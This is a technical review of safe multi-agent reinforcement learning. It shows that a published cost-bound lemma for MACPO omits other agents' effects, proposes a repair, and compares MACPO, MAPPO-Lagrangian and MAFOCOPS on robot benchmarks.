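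Line 8 as printed differs slightly from the inequality above. It multiplies each earlier agent's distance by that agent's own constant, while the proof in the appendix uses νᵐ for all of them. Only the proof's version matches Lemma 4.3.

### How the theorem would follow

Assume for now that Lemma 4.3 is true and that every agent starts the iteration within its limit. No agent's slack is negative, so the first agent's radius is at least zero. On each turn, the agent may always keep its old policy, which has a surrogate of zero and a distance of zero and therefore leaves everyone's bound unchanged. If the agent does change its policy, line 8 keeps its own bound within its threshold, and the radius does the same for the other agents' bounds. After the last turn, every agent i therefore satisfies

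Jⁱ(π) + L_Cⁱ(π′ⁱ) + νⁱ (D¹ + … + Dⁿ) ≤ cⁱ

By Lemma 4.3, the left-hand side is at least Jⁱ(π′), so the new expected cost is within its threshold and the next iteration also starts within all the limits.

The proof for reward adds only one step to the argument for teams without costs. An agent's restricted set always includes its old policy, so the best value of Lᵐ − C·Dᵐ in that set is still at least zero, and the team's return cannot fall.

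### What the proof assumes

Besides a shared reward, the proof relies on the following conditions:

- The advantages are exact in every state, including states that the team hardly ever visits. The constants depend on the largest advantage anywhere, so a single underestimated value can make a bound too low.
- The distances are maxima over all states. Gu and colleagues note that computing them can be intractable in practice. An average over states is a much weaker restriction. If a standoff in the corridor accounts for one visit in 1,000, a robot could go from even odds to near certainty of driving in, a KL divergence of about 5 in that state, and add only 0.005 to the average.
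- The starting policy is feasible. A comment in line 1 allows unsafe starting policies, but the proof does not cover them. If A is over its limit and B goes first, B's radius is negative and B has no policy to choose from. The procedure can recover only if A goes first and brings its own bound back under the threshold in one turn.
- Each agent's policy depends on the full state. The argument can still work for an agent that reacts to its current observation alone, as long as the state determines that observation and the trainer computes everything else from the full state. An agent that remembers earlier observations falls outside the proof unless its memory counts as part of the state.
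- Every agent follows the procedure. B could ignore its radius and break A's limit while staying within its own. Each agent also has to pass on how far it moved and how much slack it has left, because the next agent's radius depends on both.

The proof only requires each agent's maximization to find a policy in its set that scores at least as well as its old policy, even if it isn't the best one.

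### The missing term

In the published proof of Lemma 4.3, Gu and colleagues apply the TRPO argument to the joint policy and write the result as

Jⁱ(π′) ≤ Jⁱ(π) + L_Cⁱ(π′ⁱ) + 4α²γ max|A_Cⁱ(s, aⁱ)| / (1 − γ)²

where α is the largest total variation distance between the old and new joint policies in any state. They then replace α² with the KL divergence and split that into the agents' separate distances, as in the reward proof. These later steps are correct, but the inequality they start from is not. The TRPO argument requires the advantage of the whole joint action, A_Cⁱ(s, a). The surrogate L_Cⁱ contains only the advantage of agent i's own action, which averages over what the other agents would have done under their old policies.

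The difference disappears if only agent i changes its policy. The other agents are then a fixed part of its environment, and the lemma is the single-agent bound. If another agent changes, the surrogate misses part of the effect. The error in the TRPO bound shrinks with α² because the surrogate correctly counts the first action on which the old and new policies differ, so an error requires a second differing action. Agent i's own advantage does not count a first differing action by another agent, so one is enough to cause an error, which shrinks only in proportion to α.

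A small example, which is not from the literature but uses only the published definitions, shows how much this matters. At the start, robot B decides whether to stop in the corridor. If it stops, the next state is "blocked", where robot A incurs a cost of 1 whatever it does. Nothing happens after that step. With γ = 0.9 and a 0.1 probability that B stops, A's expected cost is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

Now let B raise its probability of stopping to 0.5. A's expected cost rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. None of A's actions affects its cost, however, so its own cost advantage is zero in every state. Its surrogate is therefore zero, and so is νᴬ, which is proportional to the largest of these advantages. Lemma 4.3 gives

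0.45 ≤ 0.09 + 0 + 0

which is false. The joint advantage contains the information that the lemma leaves out. Under the old policies, it is 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81 when B stops and −0.09 when B does not. Weighting these values by B's new probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.81 − 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.36, exactly the rise in A's cost.

In the example, one agent affects another's cost only through the next state, which is the structure Gu and colleagues had in mind when they defined the problem. Lemma 4.3 omits the first-order part of this delayed effect.

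### Crossing a threshold

Even though the lemma is false, the procedure could still stay within the limits, because the reward penalty also keeps the steps small. To test this, suppose A has a threshold of 0.1, B has no cost of its own, and the team earns a reward of 1 if B stops, perhaps because B can finish a job there.

A's slack is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. Remark B.1 divides this slack by νᴬ to get B's radius. Since νᴬ = 0, the radius is infinite and only the reward penalty limits B's step. The largest reward advantage is 0.9, so the reward constant is C = 4 × 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.1² = 324. If B raises its probability by x, the reward surrogate rises by x and the penalty is about 1,800x², so the best step is x ≈ 0.00028.

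The following steps are similar, and nothing in the procedure slows B down as A's cost approaches the threshold. A's expected cost is about 0.09975 after 37 iterations and about 0.10003 after 38, so the safety half of Theorem 4.4 is false as stated.

The excess is tiny, but the procedure cannot correct it. At the next iteration, A has no policy that brings its bound down to 0.1, because its policy has no effect on its cost. B could lower that cost, but A's slack is now negative, so B is left with no allowed policy, not even its current one. The argument that reward never falls also fails, because it depends on the old policy remaining available.

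Larger steps can raise A's expected cost more. With a KL limit of 0.01, which Schulman and colleagues used for TRPO, B could raise its probability from 0.1 to about 0.148 in one update, and A's expected cost would rise to 0.133. MACPO, the practical algorithm, uses a fixed KL limit and has each agent check only its own costs. B would have no cost to check, so nothing would stop it from raising its probability further in later updates.

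The example also works without the division by zero. Suppose A has a horn that adds 0.001 to its cost if sounded at the start, and A sounds it half the time. A's expected cost is then 0.0905, its largest own advantage is 0.0005, and νᴬ is 0.18. B's radius is finite, at 0.0095/0.18 ≈ 0.053, but it still allows B to raise its probability of stopping to about 0.224. A's expected cost would then be about 0.20, twice its threshold. The radius depends on how much A can affect its own cost, when it should depend on B's effect on that cost.

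### Why a larger constant is not enough

One fix is to compute the constant from the joint cost advantage, which includes B's influence. In the example without the horn, the largest joint advantage is 0.81, so the constant becomes 360 × 0.81 = 291.6. The bound then holds easily when B's probability jumps to 0.5, since the penalty alone is about 107.

The bound still fails for small steps. If B raises its probability by x, A's true cost rises by 0.9x, while the penalty adds only about 1,620x² to the bound. The true rise is larger whenever x is below about 0.00056, which includes B's steps of about 0.0003. With the larger constant, the radius allows a step of about 0.0004 at the 38th iteration, so that iteration still breaks the limit.

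No other constant would solve the problem, because for small steps KL divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while the missing effect shrinks in proportion to the change. With a constant 1,000 times larger, the bound would still fail, but at steps 1,000 times smaller. Small steps matter most near a threshold, because the radius shrinks as the slack decreases.

### A repair

The advantage decomposition lemma provides the missing term, since it works as well for each agent's cost as for the team's reward. Let L(m→i) be the surrogate for agent m's effect on agent i's cost. Its states come from the old joint policy, the actions of agents before m come from their new policies, and agent m's action comes from its candidate policy. Adding these surrogates over all agents m gives the full joint surrogate for agent i's cost. The TRPO bound then becomes

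Jⁱ(π′) ≤ Jⁱ(π) + Σₘ [ L(m→i) + Kⁱ Dᵐ ], where Kⁱ = 4γ max|A_Cⁱ(s, a)| / (1 − γ)²

The maximum is over joint actions. Unlike Lemma 4.3, this bound includes each agent's direct effect on agent i's cost.

The procedure changes accordingly. On its turn, agent m may choose only policies that keep the running total within the threshold for every agent i:

Jⁱ(π) + Σ [ L(l→i) + Kⁱ Dˡ ] ≤ cⁱ, with the sum over agents l = 1, …, m

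The proof works as before. If all costs start within their limits, each agent can keep its old policy, which adds nothing to any total. After the last turn, the left-hand side for each agent i is an upper bound on its new expected cost, so every cost stays within its limit. Because keeping the old policy is always an option, the reward half of the theorem also holds. The procedure no longer needs a separate radius, because each agent checks every agent's limits directly.

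In the corridor example, B's surrogate for A's cost is 0.9x. The table compares the bounds when A's cost starts at 0.09.

| B's new probability of stopping | A's true expected cost | Lemma 4.3 | Lemma 4.3 with the joint maximum | Repaired bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1002 | 0.09018 | 0.09000 | 0.09006 | 0.09024 |
| 0.101 | 0.0909 | 0.0900 | 0.0916 | 0.0925 |
| 0.11 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.243 | 0.252 |
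| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 107 | 108 |

The repaired bound is never below the true cost, though it is useless for large steps. With a slack of 0.01, it lets B raise its probability by at most about 0.0022 in one turn. B's steps shrink with the slack, so A's cost approaches 0.1 without exceeding it.

The repair loses the simplicity that made Lemma 4.3 attractive. With ten robots and one cost each, every robot must check ten cost surrogates on its turn, which makes 100 checks per iteration instead of the original procedure's ten. If each robot has three actions, the exact version also needs 59,049 joint cost advantages per state for each cost, where the original needs three values.

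A trainer working from samples would need much less. MACPO's trainer already keeps a value network for each cost and records all the agents' actions, so it could estimate the joint cost advantages from the same data and reweight them for earlier agents' changes, as it does for the reward. But each update would be harder to solve, because the explicit solution in Gu and colleagues' appendix handles only one cost constraint. The repair also would not work for independent learners, because B cannot learn A's costs, A's threshold or A's remaining slack from its own experience.

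A simpler repair keeps each agent's own surrogate and assumes the worst case for the other agents' changes. The direct effect of those changes on agent i's cost is at most 2 max|A_Cⁱ(s, a)| / (1 − γ) times the sum of the other agents' largest total variation distances. Adding this term to agent i's own surrogate and the Kⁱ penalties gives a valid bound, and the other agents need to know only agent i's slack and the size of its largest joint advantage. However, this bound is much more conservative. In the example, it counts B's change as 16.2x when the true effect is 0.9x, and B's largest allowed step falls from about 0.0022 to 0.0006. It also treats helpful changes as harmful, so once A reaches its threshold, B may not change its policy even to stop less often, unless A first lowers its own surrogate, which A cannot do here.

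### The theorem in later papers

Gu and colleagues published a journal version in 2023, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*. They again claim in the abstract that reward improves monotonically and the safety constraints are satisfied at every iteration. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) restates the journal version's cost bound, there called Lemma 2, with the same own-action surrogate and constant as in 2021. The survey presents the theorem as established and repeats the argument that suitable KL radii keep all the other agents within their thresholds.

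*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler alternative to MACPO and cites MACPO's Lemma 2 for a worst-case limit on cost violations. The corridor example also applies to its update because, as in MACPO, each agent's cost constraint covers only that agent's own costs and actions.

*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) restates the theorem for an update that has a KL limit but no cost surrogate, and comments that a suitable KL limit can satisfy the cost constraints. This is partly true, because expected cost changes continuously with the policy, so a team strictly within its limits always has some safe radius. But if another agent can raise the cost, the safe radius generally shrinks with the square of the slack, while the radius in Remark B.1 shrinks only in proportion to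 the slack. At the threshold, there may be no safe radius above zero.

In October 2026, *SafeDiSTL* still credited the theoretical procedure with bounds on reward improvement and cost feasibility "under its assumptions". It attributed the gap between theory and practice to sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches. These problems are real, but Lemma 4.3 would be false even without them.

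Some researchers have discussed ideas close to the missing term. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "global coupling" between agents that arises from their safety constraints, and treat it as an obstacle to using these methods where communication or computing power is limited. The 2025 survey suggests giving each agent a cost signal equal to the extra risk it creates for the whole team, and calls a general solution an open problem. The surrogates L(m→i) measure this kind of contribution separately for each agent at risk.

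### The same test for a shared cost

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints*, extended Lemma 4.3 to costs that depend on the joint action and count against one budget for the team. The proof is in a longer version, *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024). For any agent i, their bound is

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + L_C(π′ⁱ) + ν (D¹ + … + Dⁿ)

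They compute ν from the joint cost advantage, so the constant is no longer zero in the corridor example. But in the surrogate, agent i's action comes from its new policy and the other agents' actions come from their old ones. The result is Lemma 4.3 with the joint maximum, and it fails in the same way.

Suppose the team now incurs a cost of 1 when the corridor is blocked. With i = A, the bound fails for small changes by B. A has no influence on the cost, so the surrogate is zero, and the penalty is again too small. With i = B, the bound holds, because B is the only agent that changes. This example therefore doesn't rule out repairing the lemma by choosing the right agent.

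A bound that uses only one agent's surrogate does not work when several agents change their policies. Suppose the probability that a corridor is blocked is the average of two robots' probabilities of stopping, both initially 0.1. If each robot raises its probability by 0.0001, the expected cost rises by 0.00009. Either robot's surrogate accounts for only half of that increase, 0.000045, and the penalty adds about 0.000032. The bound is therefore about 0.000077, which is too low whichever robot is chosen as agent i. In a team of n equally influential agents, each agent's surrogate would capture only 1/n of the direct effect.

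The repair is simpler for a shared cost. When every agent's action comes from its new policy, the ordinary TRPO bound applies to the whole team, and the decomposition lemma then splits it into one term per agent. With one team budget, each agent needs only one cost surrogate on its turn, however large the team is. Aydeniz and colleagues already train the main component this requires, a joint estimator of the cost advantage, for their team constraints. Their experiments do not depend on the lemma, because their algorithm uses Lagrange multipliers and clipped updates.

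A common cost also makes the error in the original procedure less serious. In the walking-robot tasks of Gu and colleagues, where the agents share one body, Aydeniz and colleagues note that individual and team constraints are equivalent. Each agent then checks its own effect on the shared cost. The agents can still exceed the threshold together, because each may use the same slack. With a cost of 0.09 and a threshold of 0.1, two agents could each add almost 0.01 and bring the cost to nearly 0.11, and ten agents could bring it to nearly 0.19. But once the slack is gone, no agent may make a change that directly raises the cost. These tasks are therefore a weak test of Lemma 4.3, which fails most severely when one agent makes the decision and another incurs the cost.

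## From the theorem to working algorithms (2021 to 2023)

Algorithm 1 needs the exact advantage of every joint action in every state. Nobody can compute that for a walking robot, whose joint angles vary continuously. Gu and colleagues therefore turned the procedure into two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, that train neural networks on sampled episodes.

### One agent's turn in MACPO

In MACPO, each agent has its own policy network. The trainer keeps one value network for the team's reward and one for each agent's cost. Each iteration starts with the team acting under its current policies while the trainer records what happens. In the walking experiments, each batch had 16,000 steps, or 16 episodes.

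The trainer then estimates advantages with generalized advantage estimation, a standard technique. At each step, it adds the reward to the discounted predicted value of the next state, then subtracts the predicted value of the current state. The advantage estimate is a weighted sum of these differences over the current and later steps, with less weight on later ones.

On its turn, agent m looks for network parameters that solve

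maximize Lᵐ, subject to Jᵐ(π) + L_Cᵐ(π′ᵐ) ≤ cᵐ and average D_KL(πᵐ ‖ π′ᵐ) ≤ δ

This drops both of Algorithm 1's KL penalties, the one that protected the team's reward and the one in the cost limit. The fixed δ replaces the radius and limits only the average KL divergence over sampled states. Its value was 0.0065 for walking robots and 0.001 for robot arms.

The trainer then applies CPO's linear and quadratic approximations to agent m's problem. With one cost, the multipliers depend on the gradients g and b and the second-derivative matrix H only through three numbers:

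q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b, s = bᵀH⁻¹b

The first measures how much reward the agent could gain within the trust region, r measures how far the reward and cost directions agree, and s measures how much the agent could change its cost. According to the linear formula, one step can lower the cost by at most √(2δs). If the agent is over its limit by more than that, no step in the trust region can bring it back. Otherwise the trainer computes the multipliers ν and λ, which determine the step as in CPO. With several costs, s becomes a matrix and each cost has its own ν. The trainer then has to solve the dual problem, whose only unknowns are the multipliers.

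Storing H would take a lot of memory, since H has 25 million entries for a network with 5,000 parameters. The conjugate gradient method avoids this by computing H⁻¹g from repeated products of H with a vector.

A line search then tries the full step and keeps shortening it until, on the sampled data, the reward surrogate improves and the constraints are satisfied. Gu and colleagues call MACPO's constraints "hard" because of this check, but they are hard only with respect to the batch. For example, the cost limit in the Ant tasks, described below, was 0.2. Suppose that 30% of episodes contain one unsafe step and the rest contain none, so the true average cost, ignoring the discount, is 0.3. About a quarter of 16-episode batches would contain three unsafe steps or fewer, and a trainer that simply averaged the episodes in such a batch would classify the policy as safe.

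If the approximate problem has no feasible solution, the agent takes CPO's recovery step, using its own cost surrogate. Gu and colleagues give this step only for agents with a single cost. The formula scales the step to a KL divergence of δ however weak the cost gradient is, which is a weakness. In the example where robot B blocks the corridor and robot A incurs the cost, A's true cost gradient is zero, so its estimated gradient is only sampling noise. A would take a full-sized step in a random direction. The line search would probably accept it, because the same noise makes the step look good on the samples used to estimate the gradient. A could lose reward without improving safety.

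After each turn, the trainer reweights the reward advantages as HATRPO does, but the published pseudocode leaves the cost advantages unchanged. Suppose a collision follows whenever both robots enter the corridor, and A has just raised its probability of entering from 0.5 to 0.6. B's reward estimate uses 0.6, but its cost estimate still uses 0.5, so B underestimates the collision risk of entering by a sixth. This error is how the term missing from Lemma 4.3 appears in the algorithm.

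### A penalty in place of a constraint

MAPPO-Lagrangian needs no second derivatives. It subtracts a share of the cost advantage from the reward advantage:

A_λ = A − λA_C

Suppose entering the corridor has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2. With a multiplier of 0.3, the penalized advantage is 0.4, so the robot should enter more often. With a multiplier of 0.78, it is −0.56, so the robot should enter less often.

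The agent then improves PPO's clipped objective by gradient ascent. Let w be the ratio of the new to the old probability of the action. For each sample, the objective is

min( w·A_λ, clip(w, 0.8, 1.2)·A_λ )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer end of it. With A_λ = 0.4, the objective rises from 0.4 to 0.48 as the ratio goes from 1 to 1.2, and then stays flat. A robot that used to enter with probability 0.5 therefore gains nothing by going above 0.6.

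After each gradient step on the policy, the agent adjusts its multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α[(1 − γ)d + L̂_C])

Here d is the estimated cost minus the threshold, L̂_C is the estimated effect of the policy change on cost, and α is a learning rate. In the pseudocode, λ starts at zero on every agent's turn. In the experiments, each agent took five gradient steps per turn.

With the published settings, α = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, a cost 20 above its threshold raises the multiplier λ by only 0.0002 per step, or 0.001 over the turn, as long as L̂_C stays small. A penalty that small would have almost no effect. However, the settings also include a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, which is probably the value λ actually started from. If so, and if λ returned to 0.78 on every turn, it was close to a fixed penalty that the threshold hardly affected.

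Settings used in later experiments suggest the same. When Zhao and colleagues reran MAPPO-Lagrangian in 2023, they found that its performance depended heavily on this coefficient, and they chose values from 0.14 to 0.68 for different groups of tasks. For two tasks with robot hands, they set the multiplier's learning rate below one millionth. A designer who has to find the right penalty by trial and error loses much of the benefit of stating a limit. Separately, Lagrangian methods may not find the best policy for a team even when the multiplier adapts freely.

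The pseudocode has two more oddities. First, it computes the penalized advantage once, before the five steps begin and while λ is still zero. If this is taken literally, costs never influence the policy, so the notation must mean that the agent recomputes the advantage whenever λ changes. Second, it estimates an agent's expected cost by averaging the cost network's predictions over all visited states, although the constraint concerns the cost from the start of an episode. For the robot that has 500 collisions after 500 safe steps, the discounted cost from the start is about 0.65, but the average over all visited states is about 50, provided the network's predictions are accurate and account for how far the episode has run. The average is stricter about late accidents, which may be an advantage in practice, but it is not the quantity in the theorem.

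### What the theorem covers

Theorem 4.4 applies only to policies that Algorithm 1 produces, so it would cover neither MACPO nor MAPPO-Lagrangian even if Lemma 4.3 were true. The abstract of the 2021 paper blurs this distinction by introducing the two algorithms and then stating that "our methods enjoy theoretical guarantees" on both reward and safety at every iteration.

The journal version, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control*, describes the two algorithms more carefully, as approximations to the theoretical solution, but still credits MACPO with both guarantees in one of its highlights. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) write that MACPO in theory satisfies hard constraints at each iteration, while MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee them. Zhao and colleagues consider it unknown whether MAPPO-Lagrangian has any worst-case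 guarantee.

The table compares the theorem's conditions with the algorithms.

| Condition in the theorem | What the algorithms use | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact advantages for all states and actions | Value networks and a batch of sampled episodes | Any bound on errors in reward and cost |
| A limit on the largest KL divergence in any state | MACPO: a limit on the average over sampled states. MAPPO-Lagrangian: clipping | Control over changes in rare states |
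| A radius based on the other agents' slack | MACPO: a fixed δ. MAPPO-Lagrangian: a fixed clipping range | Protection of the other agents' limits |
| KL penalties on reward and cost | No penalties | The lower bound on reward and the upper bound on cost |
| An update from the exact set of safe policies | MACPO: linear and quadratic approximations with a line search. MAPPO-Lagrangian: five gradient steps | Certainty that the new policy belongs to the set |
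| Policies that depend on the full state | Policies that depend on each agent's observation | The ability to act differently in states that look the same |
| A feasible starting policy | Any starting policy, including unsafe ones | Safety in the first iterations, and a safe policy to fall back on |
| Turns in which agents know the earlier changes | The same turns, with probability ratios for reward only | Accurate cost estimates after the first turn |

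The shared reward is the one condition that carries over unchanged.

With a fixed trust region of δ = 0.0065 and γ = 0.99, CPO's worst-case formula allows a single agent to exceed its cost limit by about 1,100 × ε_C, where ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. If the limit is 0.2, ε_C would have to be below 0.0002 for the possible excess to be smaller than the limit. The formula also assumes that the other agents' policies do not change. MACPO may still keep within its limits, but because the bound is weak, the evidence for its safety has to come from experiments.

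### The first experiments

Since no public benchmark for safe multi-agent learning existed, Gu and colleagues built two. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo uses the physics simulator MuJoCo and divides a robot's body among several agents. In a task labelled 2x4, two agents control four parts each, and in 4x2, four agents control two parts each. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite does the same with robot arms that lift, stack or assemble objects. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1.

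| Task | Unsafe event | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot in a 10-metre-wide corridor | Coming within 1.8 metres of a wall, or toppling over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant in a 9-metre-wide corridor | The same | 1 |
| ManyAgent Ant in a 12-metre-wide corridor with folded walls | The same | 10 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Coming within 9 metres of a moving bomb | 5 |
| Two arms putting a peg into a hole | Moving the peg into a forbidden area | 30 |

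Gu and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds and compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with MAPPO, HAPPO and IPPO, in which every agent runs PPO independently. Both new algorithms started from unsafe policies that broke the limits, but their costs soon fell. Gu and colleagues report final costs of zero on the walking and running tasks and almost zero on the peg task. The other three algorithms exceeded the limits by a wide margin.

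MACPO's cost fell steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was less stable early in training, which Gu and colleagues attribute to its fixed number of gradient steps, since five may be too few to solve the constrained problem. They suggest taking more steps if this instability matters. The early violations do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the initial policy satisfies the constraints, but a designer who trains on a physical robot would have to accept them.

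MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and both often earned more than IPPO. On the Ant tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian also beat MAPPO, which had no cost limit. But its natural counterpart without a limit is HAPPO because, despite its name, MAPPO-Lagrangian updates the agents in turn and reweights the reward advantages as HAPPO does. Neither of the new algorithms earned more than HAPPO on any task, as one would expect if satisfying the cost limit reduces reward.

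The experiments show that the algorithms can learn to avoid costs, which is weaker than showing that they earn the best reward possible within a given cost limit. The three competing algorithms ignored costs, so they were almost certain to violate the constraints. Gu and colleagues discuss two earlier safe methods but did not compare their algorithms with either CMIX, which changes the reward to account for violations, or Safe Dec-PG, a Lagrangian method in which neighbouring agents must agree on shared parameters. HAPPO with a constant penalty for unsafe steps would have been an even more useful comparison, because MAPPO-Lagrangian may have been nearly equivalent to it.

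The tasks also suit the algorithms because agents that share one body also share its costs, and the gap in Lemma 4.3 matters least when costs are shared. On the peg task, the final cost was near zero with a limit of 30, which suggests that the limit had little influence on the final policy. Perhaps the arms could do the task just as well without entering the forbidden area.

### Robot hands

The journal version added a third benchmark, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, which uses a simulator that runs on graphics processors. According to the paper's abstract, the two algorithms matched the state of the art in balancing reward against safety on all three benchmarks.

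Zhao and colleagues describe two of the Isaac Gym tasks. In ShadowHandOver, one robot hand passes an object to another, which has to catch it. In ShadowHandReOrientation, two hands hold two objects and have to rotate them around each other. In both tasks, the cost is 1 at any step where the fourth finger of the first hand moves beyond a limit of 0.1.

For their own tests, they set the cost limits at 15 for the first task and 110 for the second. Each limit was a quarter of the cost that ordinary algorithms had reached after a tenth of the training (about 60 and 440). MAPPO-Lagrangian was slow to become safe on these tasks. In ShadowHandReOrientation, its cost eventually dropped suddenly, and its reward got much worse. MACPO's reward stayed fairly stable on the hand tasks.

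### Solving for the policy first

Zhao and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate a simpler alternative to MACPO, Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (MAFOCOPS). They argue that MACPO's approximations often leave an agent with no feasible update, and that the recovery steps then waste samples. MAFOCOPS still updates agents in turn and keeps the surrogates and the limit on average KL divergence, but it computes the ideal new action probabilities before changing the network.

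The first part has an explicit solution. With the other agents' policies fixed, both surrogates are linear in agent m's action probabilities, and the KL limit is convex. This makes the agent's problem convex, even though the whole team's problem is not. If the old policy is feasible, the best new policy is

π*(a | s) = π(a | s) · exp( [A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)] / λ ) / Z(s)

A is the agent's reward advantage, averaged over the new policies of the agents before it, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. As in CPO, ν is the weight on cost and λ controls the size of the change. Suppose robot A enters the corridor half the time, and that entering has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 1, while waiting has −1 for both. With λ = 2.2 and ν = 0, the formula raises the probability of entering from 0.5 to 0.71. With the same λ and ν = 1.3, the formula instead lowers the probability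 from 0.5 to 0.43.

A neural network usually cannot represent these probabilities exactly in every state. The second part of the method therefore uses gradient descent to minimize the network's KL divergence from π* on the sampled states. The gradient leaves out any state where the policy has already moved further than δ, and training on the batch stops once the average KL divergence reaches δ. These steps do not require second derivatives.

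In theory, the agent should find the best ν and λ for every update. Zhao and colleagues fix λ in advance and adjust only ν:

ν ← ν + α(Jᵐ(π) − cᵐ), kept between 0 and a maximum

The exact derivative has one more term, the expected cost advantage under π*, which measures how the update itself would change the cost. Zhao and colleagues set this term to zero, arguing that the new policy stays close to the old one. As a result, ν responds only to violations that have already happened. It also responds slowly. With their learning rate of 0.00005 for walking robots, a cost 50 above the limit raises ν by 0.0025 per iteration. They say their method eliminates MACPO's approximation errors, but the fixed λ, the omitted term and the projection onto a network introduce others.

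They also give an approximate bound on how far a cost can exceed its limit:

Jⁱ(π*) ≤ cⁱ + 2γ max|A_Cⁱ| / (1 − γ)² · (δ¹ + … + δⁿ)

Each δ here is an upper bound on one agent's KL divergence in any state. The bound on the excess relies on Lemma 4.3, so it has the same gap, and it applies to the ideal policy π*, not the network that approximates it. Even without these problems, it would be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and the δ of 0.0125 used for walking robots, it allows an excess of 495 × max|A_C| for two agents and 1,980 × max|A_C| for eight. Zhao and colleagues take this growth as a sign that larger teams are harder to keep safe.

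### MAFOCOPS against MACPO

On the walking and running tasks, Zhao and colleagues trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five seeds. They set the limits at half the cost that ordinary algorithms had reached after a million steps, which gave 50 for most Ant tasks, 30 for HalfCheetah, and 25 for the ManyAgent Ant tasks with six parts. The original 2021 limits of 0.2, 5 and 1 allowed almost no unsafe steps. The 2023 limits are far looser and let the agents trade some safety for reward, so the two sets of experiments test different things.

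All three safe algorithms met the looser limits, and MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward. On HalfCheetah, the three performed about equally by the end, but MAFOCOPS learned faster. MACPO did worse when six agents controlled the ManyAgent Ant than when two or three did. On the robot hands, MAFOCOPS also had a sudden drop in cost, but it recovered an acceptable reward, unlike MAPPO-Lagrangian. It ended with better results than MACPO.

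A separate test measured how much reward was lost by enforcing safety. On the two-agent Ant task, MAFOCOPS earned 96% of HAPPO's reward with 9% of its cost. On two-agent HalfCheetah, it earned only 67% of the reward with 5% of the cost. Over four tasks, it averaged 85% of the reward and 10% of the cost. Changing λ or the maximum of ν had only a modest effect on reward but could change the cost considerably. On the Ant task, the cost ranged from 9% to 21% of HAPPO's as λ varied between 1 and 5.

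The clearest advantage of MAFOCOPS is its speed. The table gives the results for a ManyAgent Ant with eight parts.

| Agents | MACPO, steps per second | MAFOCOPS, steps per second | MACPO, memory (MiB) | MAFOCOPS, memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 232 | 253 | 27.3 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 135 | 193 | 38.9 | 34.7 |
| 8 | 73 | 115 | 65.0 | 60.7 |

Both algorithms slow down as the team grows, because the agents have to update one after another. MACPO slows down more, since each agent's update includes the conjugate gradient calculation and the line search. MAFOCOPS saves little memory, and on two of the two-agent tasks it used slightly more than MACPO.

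The reward comparison is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues gave MAFOCOPS a higher KL limit than MACPO on the walking and running tasks (0.0125 against 0.008), so its agents could change their policies more at each turn. This could account for some of the faster learning. On the robot-hand tasks, the limits were much closer (0.01 and 0.009), and MAFOCOPS still finished ahead. That result is better evidence for the method itself, though it comes from only two tasks.

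## Why Lagrange multipliers can fail for agents that act separately (2023 to 2024)

A Lagrangian method assumes that the right penalty will lead to the best policy that satisfies the constraints. Chen and colleagues showed that this can fail for a team, even if the multipliers adapt freely and every calculation is exact, because each agent must randomize independently.

### The duality gap

For a multiplier λ, let d(λ) be the highest penalized score that any policy can reach. The penalty term never lowers the score of a policy within the limit below its reward, so d(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward within the limit. The lowest value of d(λ) over all multipliers is the tightest of these bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between it and that best reward.

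The first section described a hasty policy that earns 10 at a cost of 8 and a careful one that earns 8 at a cost of 5. Suppose these are the only policies and the threshold is 6.5. Only the careful policy is feasible, so the best feasible reward is 8. The penalized scores are 10 − 1.5λ for the hasty policy and 8 + 1.5λ for the careful one. The maximum of the two is smallest at λ = 2/3, where both equal 9, so the gap is 1.

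If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the policies, its expected reward is 9 and its expected cost is 6.5. The mixture is feasible and closes the gap.

### Why a single agent has no gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a single agent can always close the gap by mixing. Their theorem assumes bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that it spends on each state and action:

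ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected reward and expected costs are linear in ρ. For example, J(π) = Σ R(s, a) ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ), summed over states and actions. The set of occupation measures is also convex, so the average of any two is the occupation measure of some policy. That policy chooses action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), where ρ is the average and the sum runs over all actions a′. If the hasty policy accounts for three quarters of the visits to a state, its action probabilities get three quarters of the weight in that state.

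A single policy can therefore match the expected reward and cost of choosing at random between two others. This makes the best achievable reward a concave function of the cost limits, so the duality gap is zero when Slater's condition also holds. Paternain and colleagues extended the result to neural networks. If a network can imitate any policy to within ε in every state, its occupation measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the gap stays small for a sufficiently flexible network.

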